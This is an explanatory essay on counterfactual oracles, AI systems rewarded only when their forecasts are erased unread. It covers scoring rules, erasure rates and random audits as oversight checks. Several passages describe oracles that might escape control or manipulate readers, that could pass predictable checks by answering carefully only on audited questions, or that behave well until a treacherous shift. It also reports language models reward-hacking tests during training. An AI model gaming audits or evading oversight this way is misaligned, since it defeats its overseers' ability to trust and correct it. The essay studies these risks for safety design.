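# Training and checking a counterfactual oracle when its answers are rarely or never erased

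## What a counterfactual oracle is and where its training data comes from

A counterfactual oracle is an AI system that answers questions about the future and earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its inventors meant it for forecasts that change their own outcome. For example, a widely trusted forecast of a large profit can increase a company's profit by encouraging investors and customers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy within a week and causes it, because investors lose confidence. Other forecasts make themselves less accurate. Traders who learn next week's predicted share price will trade on it, which may move the price away from the prediction.

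A self-confirming prediction is one that comes true because somebody published it. Social scientists and philosophers debated such predictions long before they became a concern in AI safety. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) traces the debate back to Morgenstern in 1928. In AI safety, the problem arises with oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. Restricting a powerful system to answering questions may not keep it harmless, because people act on the answers. A reward for accuracy can therefore favour an answer that makes the future easy to predict over one that describes the future as it would otherwise have been. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed the counterfactual oracle to address this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

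### Scoring a forecast that moves its outcome

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, a formula S(F, o) that scores a forecaster's answer o against the true value F. Under such a rule, the forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its expected value for F, E(F). A familiar example is negative squared error, −(F − o)², which has expected value −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)². The answer does not affect the variance, so the expected score is highest when o = E(F). Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general recipe in which any strictly convex differentiable function g yields a proper rule g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule plus F², which the answer cannot change.

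All of this assumes that the answer does not affect F. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when it does. They count a forecast as honest if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication, which makes it a fixed point of the map from published forecasts to the beliefs they produce. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast where a different forecast has a higher expected score.

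Their bank-run example shows how bad this can get. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the model, the probability of a run after publication is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. But under the quadratic scoring rule, a version of squared error for probabilities, the AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. That announcement has an expected score of 0.892, against 0.82 for the accurate forecast of 10%, under which the bank would probably have survived.

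### The design, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its escape from human control. They then design the episode, meaning one question with its answer and outcome, so that such an output earns no reward.

Users ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer o, which nobody has yet seen. A random draw then determines whether the system releases or withholds the answer. Usually the system releases it, and people read it only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down. With some small probability, the erasure rate ε, the system permanently withholds the answer from every reader. An automatic scorer stores the answer, waits for the true value of F, and gives the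 oracle a reward of S(F, o). This withholding is an erasure, written E, and the course of events that follows is the erasure world, in which the company trades without anyone having seen the forecast.

The whole reward fits in one line:

R = I_E S(F, o)

Here I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Read answers contribute nothing, so the expected reward for an answer o is ε times the expected score given E. In an erasure nobody reads o, which means that o cannot affect F, and E(F | E, o) is the same number as E(F | E) whatever the answer. The assumption that failed for the bank now holds, and the proper scoring rule does its ordinary work: the answer with the highest expected reward is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody sees the forecast. (The factor ε scales the expected reward of every answer alike, so its size drops out of the comparison as long as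 it is above zero.)

Everitt and colleagues reached the same result using a diagram with arrows showing cause and effect between the answer, the world and the reward. In their description, the flip of a biased coin decides whether people will read the answer. If they will, the reward is fixed at zero, so no arrow leads from the world to the reward. If the answer is erased, the reward depends on the world, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both a motive to influence events and the means to do so in the same episode.

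Two of the guarantee's conditions bear on the training data. First, the scorer must be able to learn the true value of F in the erasure world. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, or the answer can't be scored. Second, users who lose an answer must resist putting the same question to a second oracle and reading its reply. If they do so, the first oracle's best answer becomes a prediction of a world that the second oracle has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke write this prediction as E(F | E₁), and the prediction for a world free of both forecasts as E(F | E₁, E₂).

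*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a later variant that does not use the reward. The machine predicts the next observation in a sequence, and a special symbol in the record marks each erasure. To get a counterfactual prediction, the user adds that symbol to the end of the history and has the machine predict what comes next. The difference between the predictions with and without the symbol is an estimate of how far publication would move the outcome. This variant still appears to need erasures, because a history in which the symbol has never occurred contains no examples of what follows it.

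### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem. They invented 26 companies and trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the profit of a named company. If an erasure happens, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people read the forecast, the company makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit.

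Company 20, for example, has an erased profit of 6, so a fully trained oracle answers 6. Once the public has read that answer, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the answer is 1.8 too low as a plain forecast. The forecast that would have come true on publication is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x. This is 75% more than the erased profit.

An ordinary predictor, trained on whatever happens after people read its forecasts, would drift toward 10.5. If it first predicts 6, the outcome is 7.8. If it then predicts 7.8, the outcome is 8.88, and predicting 8.88 leads to roughly 9.53. Its measured error shrinks toward zero as this continues, so its training record would look excellent. The counterfactual oracle stays at 6 because the 7.8 never enters its training data.

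The drawback is a lasting error on read answers. For a company with erased profit f, the trained oracle answers f, but the outcome when the answer is read is 1.3f, a gap of 0.3f. For the first company, the answer is 25 and the outcome is 32.5. The squared gap is 0.09f², and the average of f² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error settles at about 19. The published plot fits this calculation, since error on erased answers goes to zero and error on read answers does not. More training would not help, because the network has already learned to give the answers that its training rewards.

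How much this matters depends on what the user wanted to know. Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" because anyone who has read the answer is no longer in the situation it assumes. For an investor who wants to know what company 20 will earn after the forecast is published, the objection is correct, and 6 is the wrong number. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values that remains correct after publication, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. For a warning, the counterfactual answer is the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where the best outcome is that people read the prediction and act to prevent what it describes. A self-confirming answer to such a question would do more harm than no answer.

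### Counting the training data

The horizontal axis of that plot counts only erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke had a good reason for this choice, since the network gets no feedback from the other episodes. But the plot would therefore look much the same at any erasure rate above zero, so it doesn't show how many questions the users had to ask.

At an erasure rate of ε, collecting n erasures takes n/ε questions on average. The learning curves are marked every 500 erased episodes, an interval that represents about 5,000 questions at an erasure rate of 10% and about 500,000 at 0.1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure, with their scores added together, which reduces the number of random draws but not the number of questions per scored answer. At ε = 0, learning never begins because the scorer never runs and every answer gets a reward of zero.

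A counterfactual oracle is trained by ordinary supervised learning, with an unusual way of picking the examples. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai points out that an erasure just means that the current episode has become a training example. The question is the input, the eventual outcome is the label, and the loss is the distance between the label and an answer that nobody could read until the label existed. The training set is a random sample of the questions users really ask, and every label in it comes from the erasure world. Answers that people read, however many there are, come with outcomes from the other world, in which company 20 makes 7.8.

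Users have a reason to keep ε low, because each erasure deprives them of an answer they asked for. Some designs set it to zero. In the oracle of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in a "planning world", a model that the system uses to work out its answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite an earlier scheme of counterfactual disconnection as an inspiration, but they train their predictor on a fixed dataset and keep the consequences of published predictions out of that training run. Their system treats publication as an outside intervention whose effects it can forecast like anything else. Neither design draws on real erasures, so anything it captures about a world without its forecasts must come from another source.

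There are three views about how much a shortage of erasures matters. The most relaxed is that any chance of erasure above zero is enough, because the best answer is E(F | E) at every such rate and a capable oracle will work it out. Another view treats erasures as random spot checks, so that good performance on the erased answers is also evidence about the read ones, because the draw comes after the answer and the oracle cannot foresee it. The sceptical view is that rare erasures leave the learned behaviour undetermined, since many different systems could fit the same few scored answers but give different answers to everything else.

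## The view that any chance of erasure above zero is enough

The argument for very rare erasures is that ε multiplies the expected reward of every answer alike, so its size affects how much the oracle loses by giving a worse answer, but not which answer is best. Under the squared-error rule, an answer o earns ε(o − E(F | E))² less expected reward than the best one. For company 20, which has an erased profit of 6 and a self-confirming forecast of 10.5, the oracle loses 20.25ε by answering 10.5. That is about 2 if the system erases one answer in ten, and about 0.002 if it erases one in 10,000. This loss is above zero at any positive rate, so an oracle that always picks the answer with the highest expected reward will answer 6.

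This would be very useful to users, who could read all but one answer in a million while the oracle still had no incentive to distort any of them.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the design without an erasure rate. Its diagram is a "twin network" with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

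### Acting as if an erasure were certain

The argument about ε is a special case of a more general theorem. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that receives a constant reward c unless some event happens. Applied to erasures, the value of any plan is

(1 − ε)c + εV

where V is the plan's expected reward given an erasure. The first term is the same for every plan, so the agent behaves exactly as if it believed the erasure were certain. They compare this to betting on a coin. Someone whose payoff is fixed if the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone who is sure of tails.

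The theorem requires that the agent can't affect the event's probability, a property called "unriggable". Without this requirement, an oracle trained with the squared-error rule that could influence the draw would try to avoid erasures, because an erased answer never scores above zero and a read answer scores exactly zero.

Their running example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to people wearing them. Half of the attendees are adults, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two-thirds of the time. Humans check the ID of 1% of attendees, correct any wrong wristband and deduct one point from the robot's score for each error. The robot earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. It does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with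 about 0.50 for judging by appearance. If the reward counts only when a human checks, the robot acts as if humans checked everyone and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

The idea is older than the oracle design. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people, and asked how to make the AI indifferent to the explosives. A participant in an online discussion, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, suggested doing the same for an oracle by sending its answers through a quantum process with an "infinitesimal chance" of erasing them. Another participant had proposed changing the AI's prior probabilities rather than its reward, so that it believed the favoured event was certain. Both methods lead to the same choices beforehand, but an oracle with a modified reward has accurate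 beliefs throughout, whereas one that was certain of erasure would later find that people had read its answer, which it had considered impossible.

The most extreme version is a thought experiment about a "false thermodynamic miracle". A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas and almost always arrives intact. Very rarely, the molecules happen to move in a way that overwrites it with random bits. Engineers give an AI a utility function that is constant in every world where this miracle doesn't happen. They send a 100-bit code down the wire to switch on a second AI, which starts only if it receives exactly that code.

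The first AI predicts that the code will almost certainly arrive. But its actions affect its utility only if a miracle replaces the code with 100 random bits, and the chance that those bits match the code is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. It therefore acts as if the second AI will almost certainly stay off. Once the code arrives, the first AI's actions can affect its utility only if a miracle replaced the code with an identical one. From then on it acts as if that had happened, which looks from the outside like ordinary behaviour in a world where the second AI is on.

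It might seem that the first AI should prepare in advance for this reversal, since it can see it coming. It has no reason to. If the miracle has probability δ, the worlds that matter divide into those where the code is spoiled, with probability δ(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), and those where it survives by coincidence, with probability δ2⁻¹⁰⁰. The first group outweighs the second by about 10³⁰ to one, whatever the value of δ. An erasure plays the same role for an oracle as the miracle does here, so on this reasoning an erasure rate of one in a million is more than generous. (A near-impossible erasure might also imply a different past, which would change the correct answer itself.)

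### Prediction without a reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the counterfactual oracle needed a reward at all. Armstrong concluded that it did not, and proposed the sequence predictor, which answers as if the erasure symbol had just appeared in its record. This works only if no information about the prediction leaks during an erasure. Armstrong also describes a version without the symbol, for a machine with a causal model of the world. This version picks the prediction that would best fit the next observation if an erasure happened.

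This strengthens the case for rare erasures in one respect. Neither version contains ε or an expected reward that would shrink as erasures become rarer. A machine that already has the right conditional probabilities can look up the one it needs.

The erasure rate returns once somebody has to train the machine. Suppose the developers minimize its average error over the whole record. The quantity they minimize is

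(1 − ε)L_read + εL_erased

where the two Ls are the average errors on read and erased episodes. At an erasure rate of one in 10,000, a change that reduces the error on erased episodes by 1 is not worth making if it increases the error on read episodes by more than about 0.0001. A network with limited capacity will therefore spend almost all of it on the world in which people read the predictions. Training on erased episodes alone avoids this competition, but it leaves the network with only those episodes to learn from.

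### Who already knows the answer

These arguments all describe what an ideal optimizer would do with knowledge it already has. In their work on indifference, Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world. A proper scoring rule gets the oracle to report what it believes about the erasure world. If it wrongly believes that company 20 will make 9 after an erasure, 9 is still its best answer at every erasure rate above zero.

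In their paper on oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. This is sensible for safety, since a weaker oracle is less likely to find an output that would free it. But for accuracy the weaker oracle is the harder case, so the assumption favors the design. In another online discussion, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asked whether the design assumed just a stronger form of modern machine learning. A second participant was also unsure, and replied that somebody still had to work out which capabilities would make such an oracle safe and useful.

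*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes a similar gap between theory and practice. Developers could in theory build any of the planners it describes by training a system on a suitable reward, but this might take impractically long, so the paper recommends adapting the learning system to each design so that training time stays reasonable. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction for their predictor, which has no reward. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its prior and dataset. More computing power can bring the predictor closer to that target, but the target can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

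The incentive argument therefore shows that any positive erasure rate removes a motive for misreporting. But it does not show how the oracle came to know anything about the erasure world, or how well a real system would learn from a handful of erasures.

### No erasures at all

At ε = 0, even the ideal optimizer has no single best answer. The conditional expectation E(F | E) equals E(F × I_E) divided by the probability of E, which is now zero divided by zero, and every answer has an expected reward of zero. For company 20, the accurate 6, the self-confirming 10.5 and an output that would free the oracle all tie, so the oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone or to be accurate. Even at an erasure rate of 10⁻³⁰, by contrast, 6 is the only best answer.

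A result about decision markets helps show that changing the scoring rule can't fix this. In a decision market, experts predict what would follow from each possible action, and a decision maker then chooses one. Only predictions about the chosen action can be scored. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true chances are 70% and 80% can profit only by correcting the figure for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has a reason to understate B's chance so that the manager hires A.

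They proved that a scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy in such a market if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The proof that this condition is necessary also applies to oracles. Two oracles might agree about everything except what would happen after an erasure. If erasures never happen, any given answer has the same expected reward for both, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own honest answer.

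An ideal optimizer responds to the erasure rate it believes in, so users might try to bluff by announcing a rate of one in a million and never erasing anything. This could work against an oracle that believed them, but the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume might well see through it. Another oracle might estimate the rate from experience using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. After a million answers had been read and none erased, it would still put the chance of an erasure at about one in a million. That would preserve its incentive, but it would never receive a score that could correct a wrong answer.

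The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the tie because its answer is always erased in its planning world, leaving a blank screen, so the incentive there is at full strength. But the blank screen never occurs naturally in the record the system learns its model from.

### Small incentives

An incentive that never reaches zero can still become too small to matter. Suppose that some extra work would raise the oracle's expected score in an erasure by G, and that the work costs the oracle c whether or not an erasure follows. The work pays only if

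εG > c

In the toy problem, the 26 erased profits run from 0 to 25, with a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 56.25. An oracle that ignored the company's name and always answered 12.5 would score an average of 56.25 points less per erased episode than a fully accurate one. Using the name is therefore worth 56.25ε points per question. If using it also carried a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it would stop being worthwhile once erasures became rarer than one in 5,625.

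Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle faces no such penalty, and an optimizer that loses nothing by computing would do the work at any positive erasure rate. Real systems may have to trade accuracy against speed or computing time, and a developer who penalizes long computations creates this kind of penalty. A participant in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* relied on something similar when describing agents as "naturally lazy" because acting carries a penalty. Such laziness is useful there because it keeps an agent from interfering with an event it is indifferent to, but it would lead an oracle with very rare erasures to give careless answers.

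Small faults in the reward are also more damaging when erasures are rare. The design requires that the oracle get exactly the same reward for every answer people read. Suppose a flaw gives it b extra points whenever people read a self-confirming answer. For company 20, the oracle then prefers 10.5 to 6 if (1 − ε)b is greater than 20.25ε. This means b must exceed 2.25 points at an erasure rate of 10%, but only about 0.002 points at a rate of one in 10,000.

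### Larger rewards for rarer erasures

An obvious remedy is to divide each reward by the erasure rate:

R′ = I_E S(F, o) / ε

The expected value of R′ is E(S | E), with no factor of ε. The work that was worthwhile only if εG > c is now worthwhile whenever G > c, and the flaw in the previous example would have to be worth more than 20 points at any erasure rate. Chen and colleagues make the same correction in decision markets by dividing each score by the probability of the action the decision maker chose. Honesty requires the correction there because an expert's prediction can change that probability. An oracle can't change ε, so it would report honestly without the correction, which only restores the strength of the incentive.

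But a very small chance of erasure makes the rewards rare and very large. With ε = 1/10,000 and scores of up to 1, an average of 9,999 in every 10,000 episodes give no reward, and the remaining one gives a reward of up to 10,000. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their markets, where the decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability of some action approaches zero.

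The variance shows how much harder it becomes to learn from such a reward. An erasure has probability ε and multiplies the squared score by 1/ε², so the average of R′² is E(S² | E)/ε. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(R′) = E(S² | E)/ε − E(S | E)²

For a given set of scores, making erasures ten times rarer therefore makes the variance roughly ten times larger. If every erased answer scores 1, the variance is 1/ε − 1. At an erasure rate of one in 10,000, the variance is 9,999, so the reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 100. Estimating the mean to within 10% (one standard error) would take about a million episodes. A run of 10,000 episodes would have a 37% chance of containing no erasures, and therefore no reward.

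This noise is just as large relative to the mean without rescaling, because multiplying a signal by a constant multiplies its noise by the same constant. The unscaled rewards have a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is again 100 times the mean. The larger rewards help an oracle that already knows the probabilities and is deciding whether the expected benefit justifies the effort, but they give no extra information to a system that has to learn from its rewards which answers are good. They can also make training less stable, because a single erasure may cause a very large update. If developers capped each reward at 100 to prevent this, the average reward would fall to 0.01.

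A developer who knows which episodes were erasures can more simply train on those alone, without scaling them up. This removes the noise from the random draw, and each erased answer then contributes as much to training as it would at any other erasure rate. The million episodes in the example above would supply about 100 erased answers.

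## The view that erasures are random spot checks

A hundred erased answers out of a million may be too few to teach an oracle much, but they can still show how well it is doing. In the same way, a factory that tests 100 light bulbs picked at random from a million learns something about the bulbs it never tests.

### Labelling a random sample

Christiano set out this view in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually build a predictor by collecting labelled examples, training the system on them and then deploying it. This can fail if the world changes so that the old examples no longer resemble new cases, or if the system has learned a coincidence that held only in the training examples. Both problems come from a difference between the training examples and the cases the system handles in use. Christiano's remedy, which he calls counterfactual oversight, is to keep training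 the system on a small random sample of the cases it handles after deployment. Developers choose which cases to label only after the system has handled them.

In an earlier version, *Human in counterfactual loop*, the label is a person's judgment. A machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment consults a human about perhaps 0.001% of its decisions. For the rest, it does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

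Wei Dai recognized the counterfactual oracle, with its random choice of training examples, as the same idea. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds two requirements. The oracle must never stop learning, and its labels must be independent of it, so the people or systems producing them may see the question but not the oracle's answer.

### Why the draw comes after the answer

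Let L be the loss an answer would get if it were erased. Every answer has such a loss, including the read ones, although the scorer measures it only in an erasure. If the draw is independent of the question, the answer and the outcome that would follow an erasure, then

E(L | E) = E(L × I_E) / ε = E(L) × ε / ε = E(L)

so the average loss on erased answers equals the average over all answers.

Making the draw after the oracle answers protects this independence, because there is no result for the oracle to discover beforehand. If the system instead erased every hundredth answer and the oracle could count, the oracle could answer those questions carefully and the others carelessly, and it would pass every check.

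*Human in counterfactual loop* puts the coin flip first. This also works, but somebody has to keep the result secret from the machine. A late draw can fail too if the random numbers are predictable. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure generator to choose training cases. That seems reasonable for today's learning systems, but less so for the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and his co-author assume.

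Exemptions cause a similar problem. Suppose users never allow urgent answers to be erased, these make up 20% of all answers, and the oracle's average loss in the checks is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average covers only the other 80% of answers. The overall average could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24, and more checks would not narrow the range.

### What n erasures show

For a fixed oracle with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n randomly chosen losses is likely to be from the true average:

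P(|measured − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. With 95% confidence, the measured average is within about 0.14 of the true one after 100 erasures and within about 0.04 after 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the oracle or the number of read answers, so 100 erasures give the same precision for a million answers as for ten thousand.

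These margins can be wide. Squared errors in the toy problem with 26 companies can reach 625, so a margin of 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale is about 27 points of squared error. An oracle that ignores the company's name has an average squared error of only 56.25. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of losses, and other bounds are tighter when the losses vary little.

Users may care more about how often the oracle fails badly. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A hundred clean erasures therefore suggest a failure rate below about 3%, and a thousand suggest one below about 0.3%. Small samples can't rule out much higher rates. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a test of AI agents, an agent corrected a contract price 16 times without doing any damage, but the 95% interval for its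 damage rate reached 21%. For tasks with eight clean runs, the interval reached 37%.

The rate can also give a misleading impression of safety. At an erasure rate of ε, asking N questions produces about εN erasures. Finding no bad answers in them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/(εN), which amounts to 3/ε bad answers across all N questions, however large N is. At an erasure rate of 1%, about 300 bad answers could have gone out without the checks catching any. At one in 10,000, about 30,000 could have.

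### When the oracle keeps learning

An oracle that keeps learning is a different predictor after each update, so the version people use is not quite the same as any version the scorer checked. The bounds still hold in a weaker form because each version answers before it receives the label. Given everything that happened earlier, the gap between a version's loss and its expected loss averages zero, and these gaps tend to cancel out as independent errors do. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001), in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, proved bounds on the risk of predictors obtained from any online learning algorithm.

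The margins are still about 0.14 and 0.04, but they now apply to the average over all the checked versions. Suppose an oracle's loss averages 0.1 over 900 checks and then 0.6 over the next 100. The overall average is 0.15, which hides most of the decline. Averaging only the last 100 checks reveals it, but with the wider margin. The figure of 3/ε bad answers still holds if the oracle changes, because the chance that k bad answers in a row all escape erasure is (1 − ε)^k whatever the oracle learned between them, as long as it could not foresee the draws.

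Users who look at the record after every erasure and stop when they are satisfied also need a wider margin. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a bound that remains valid however long the checking continues. It puts the error rate below 7% after 256 checks without an error and below 2.1% after 1,024, while the 3/n rule gives 1.2% and 0.3%. Part of the difference comes from letting the user choose among three configurations of the system. Reusing old checks to pick the best of several new versions invalidates this kind of guarantee. The proof in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) requires developers to finalize each version before they see the fresh batch that tests it.

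Older checks are also weaker evidence, because the failure rate may have changed since they were made. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), which studies random audits of automated fraud decisions, adds an allowance for drift equal to the fastest plausible change in risk multiplied by the average age of the checks. If an oracle's failure rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week and the average check is ten weeks old, the allowance is one percentage point. No number of clean checks could then certify that the current failure rate is below 1%. When erasures are rare, collecting a given number of checks takes longer, which raises their average age and so the allowance.

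An oracle's users can get more from a few fresh checks by combining them with less reliable labels that are easier to get. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels and a small set of true labels to correct the bias in those predictions. Its limit on false alarms holds however good or bad the predictions are. In tests that included monitoring a language model, the method tracked changes in risk more accurately and quickly than existing methods. An oracle's users could try this method, but their second model would have to predict what happens in the erasure world, and they would still need some true labels in every round.

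### Averages and disasters

An average is good enough only if no single answer matters very much. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano defines a low-stakes setting as one in which people care about a system's average behaviour over long periods and very little about any small number of decisions. Continued training can then cope with a changing world, because the system does badly for a while and recovers before the losses add up. His target is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of order

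ρk√T

over T decisions, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the delay before the system can learn from it. The loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. But an oracle that learns only from erasures gives about 1/ε answers between corrections, so rare erasures lengthen the delay.

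In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano argues that ordinary machine learning typically can't reliably avoid failures that are too bad to happen even once, unless it makes strong statistical assumptions. At an erasure rate of 1%, for example, a single disastrous answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers. Showing that disasters happen less than once in a million answers would take about three million erasures without a disaster, or 300 million questions at that rate. Christiano suggests having an adversary search for situations that lead to a catastrophe, so that the system can train on them in advance. This requires a judge that can recognize a catastrophe in an invented situation. An oracle's scorer can't do this because it only measures the distance between an answer and an outcome.

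Even without disasters, the average can mislead users who act on only some of the answers. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes two models that had almost the same failure rate in random audits, 24.7% and 25.2%. When the researchers used the models to select designs, the first never failed and the second always did. The second model's errors were concentrated among the designs it rated highest, which a uniform sample rarely includes. An investor who asks about all 26 companies and buys the one with the highest forecast takes the same risk. The paper's solution is to audit the selected candidate. The oracle's users could do this by erasing all 26 forecasts together and scoring the highest one.

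Finally, L is a loss in the erasure world, so the checks do not measure the lasting error on answers that people read. They also cannot show whether an accurate answer would harm or manipulate its readers, because nobody reads an erased answer.

### Random checks on language models

Recent research on language models supports the claim that developers need some independent checks. Developers often train these models with automatic rewards, such as a reward for code that passes a set of tests, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the training record has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. So no monitor with access to only this record can detect the cheating, however long the record is. They also showed that auditing some of the answers can reduce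 cheating and increase correct answers, provided the correction is stronger than the pressure from the faulty reward.

That condition mattered in the experiments reported in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small language model that already cheated in about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems. In one setup, reliable audits examined a random third of the answers that had passed the tests and penalized any cheating they found. By the last ten of 40 training steps, cheating had risen to between 36% and 56% of attempts, depending on the run and on whether the audits covered single answers or whole groups. Without audits it reached 53%. Aiming the audits at the problems where the fewest attempts had passed almost eliminated cheating, with about half as many checks.

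Random audits did better on a second task when Li and colleagues scaled up each correction to make up for the answers they had not audited, much as an oracle's developers might divide its rewards by ε. Cheating fell below 1%, but the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with targeted audits. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of the corrections and the way the audits were allocated.

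These results are weaker evidence against random erasures than they may appear. In the experiments, every cheating answer that escaped an audit still earned the full reward for passing the tests. An oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so unless the reward has a flaw, its rare checks don't have to outweigh a similar incentive to cheat.

Plain random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, though, whatever the reward. Detecting at least one failure with 90% probability takes about 230 random checks if 1% of answers fail, and about 2,300 if 0.1% do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) therefore recommends choosing some audits based on signs of risk and keeping some random to track trends. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes sampling some cases more heavily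 than others and reweighting the results. An oracle's users could likewise erase answers to risky questions more often, as long as every answer kept some chance of erasure.

### How much data training needs

Christiano thinks the demand for labels is manageable because a capable system can learn most of what it needs from other data. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict, without having seen any boxes dropped, that the speaker will object to a plan that involves dropping them. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* suggests that a sophisticated learner that uses both labelled and unlabelled data would need about as much data in total as one that uses no labels. Christiano accepts that a weak system might have to consult its overseer regularly, but many similar systems could share the labels.

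*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) gives some mathematical support for learning from few labels. It studies a forecaster that makes a prediction and then learns the true outcome only if it requests it. The paper proves that the forecaster's average error can approach that of the best constant prediction even if the number of requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the fraction of labelled rounds can shrink toward zero. But the best constant prediction is a low standard, and in the toy problem it would be the same answer for every company.

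The boxes example also suits predicting an overseer better than predicting a market. A person's other remarks reveal a lot about what they would say if asked. When everyone reads the forecasts about a company, data about the company may reveal much less about how it would do without them. If so, an oracle could need many erasures to learn its task, even though a few hundred are enough to measure how well it has learned.

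### Problems that random checks leave open

Wei Dai did not think random selection made oracles safe. An oracle built with current methods might behave very badly while it was still adjusting to a change in the world. Its attempt to predict people approximately might produce something that reasons like a human but has different values. The oracle might also predict that a hostile government or AI will one day control its training signal, and start giving answers that serve that future controller. Or it might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the signal at a particular moment. In either case, it could pass every check until it changed its behaviour.

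A commenter in the same discussion raised a problem with oracles owned by different groups. If each group draws its erasures separately, one oracle's answer is usually public when another's is erased, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other's forecast has influenced. Suppose two such oracles predict the profit of company 20, each with an erasure rate of 1%, and the public reacts to either forecast in the same way. Their common answer x settles at the solution of x = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x), which is about 10.4. This is almost the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, and it would look accurate when checked against either oracle's erased answers. If a shared draw erased both answers together, both oracles would forecast 6.

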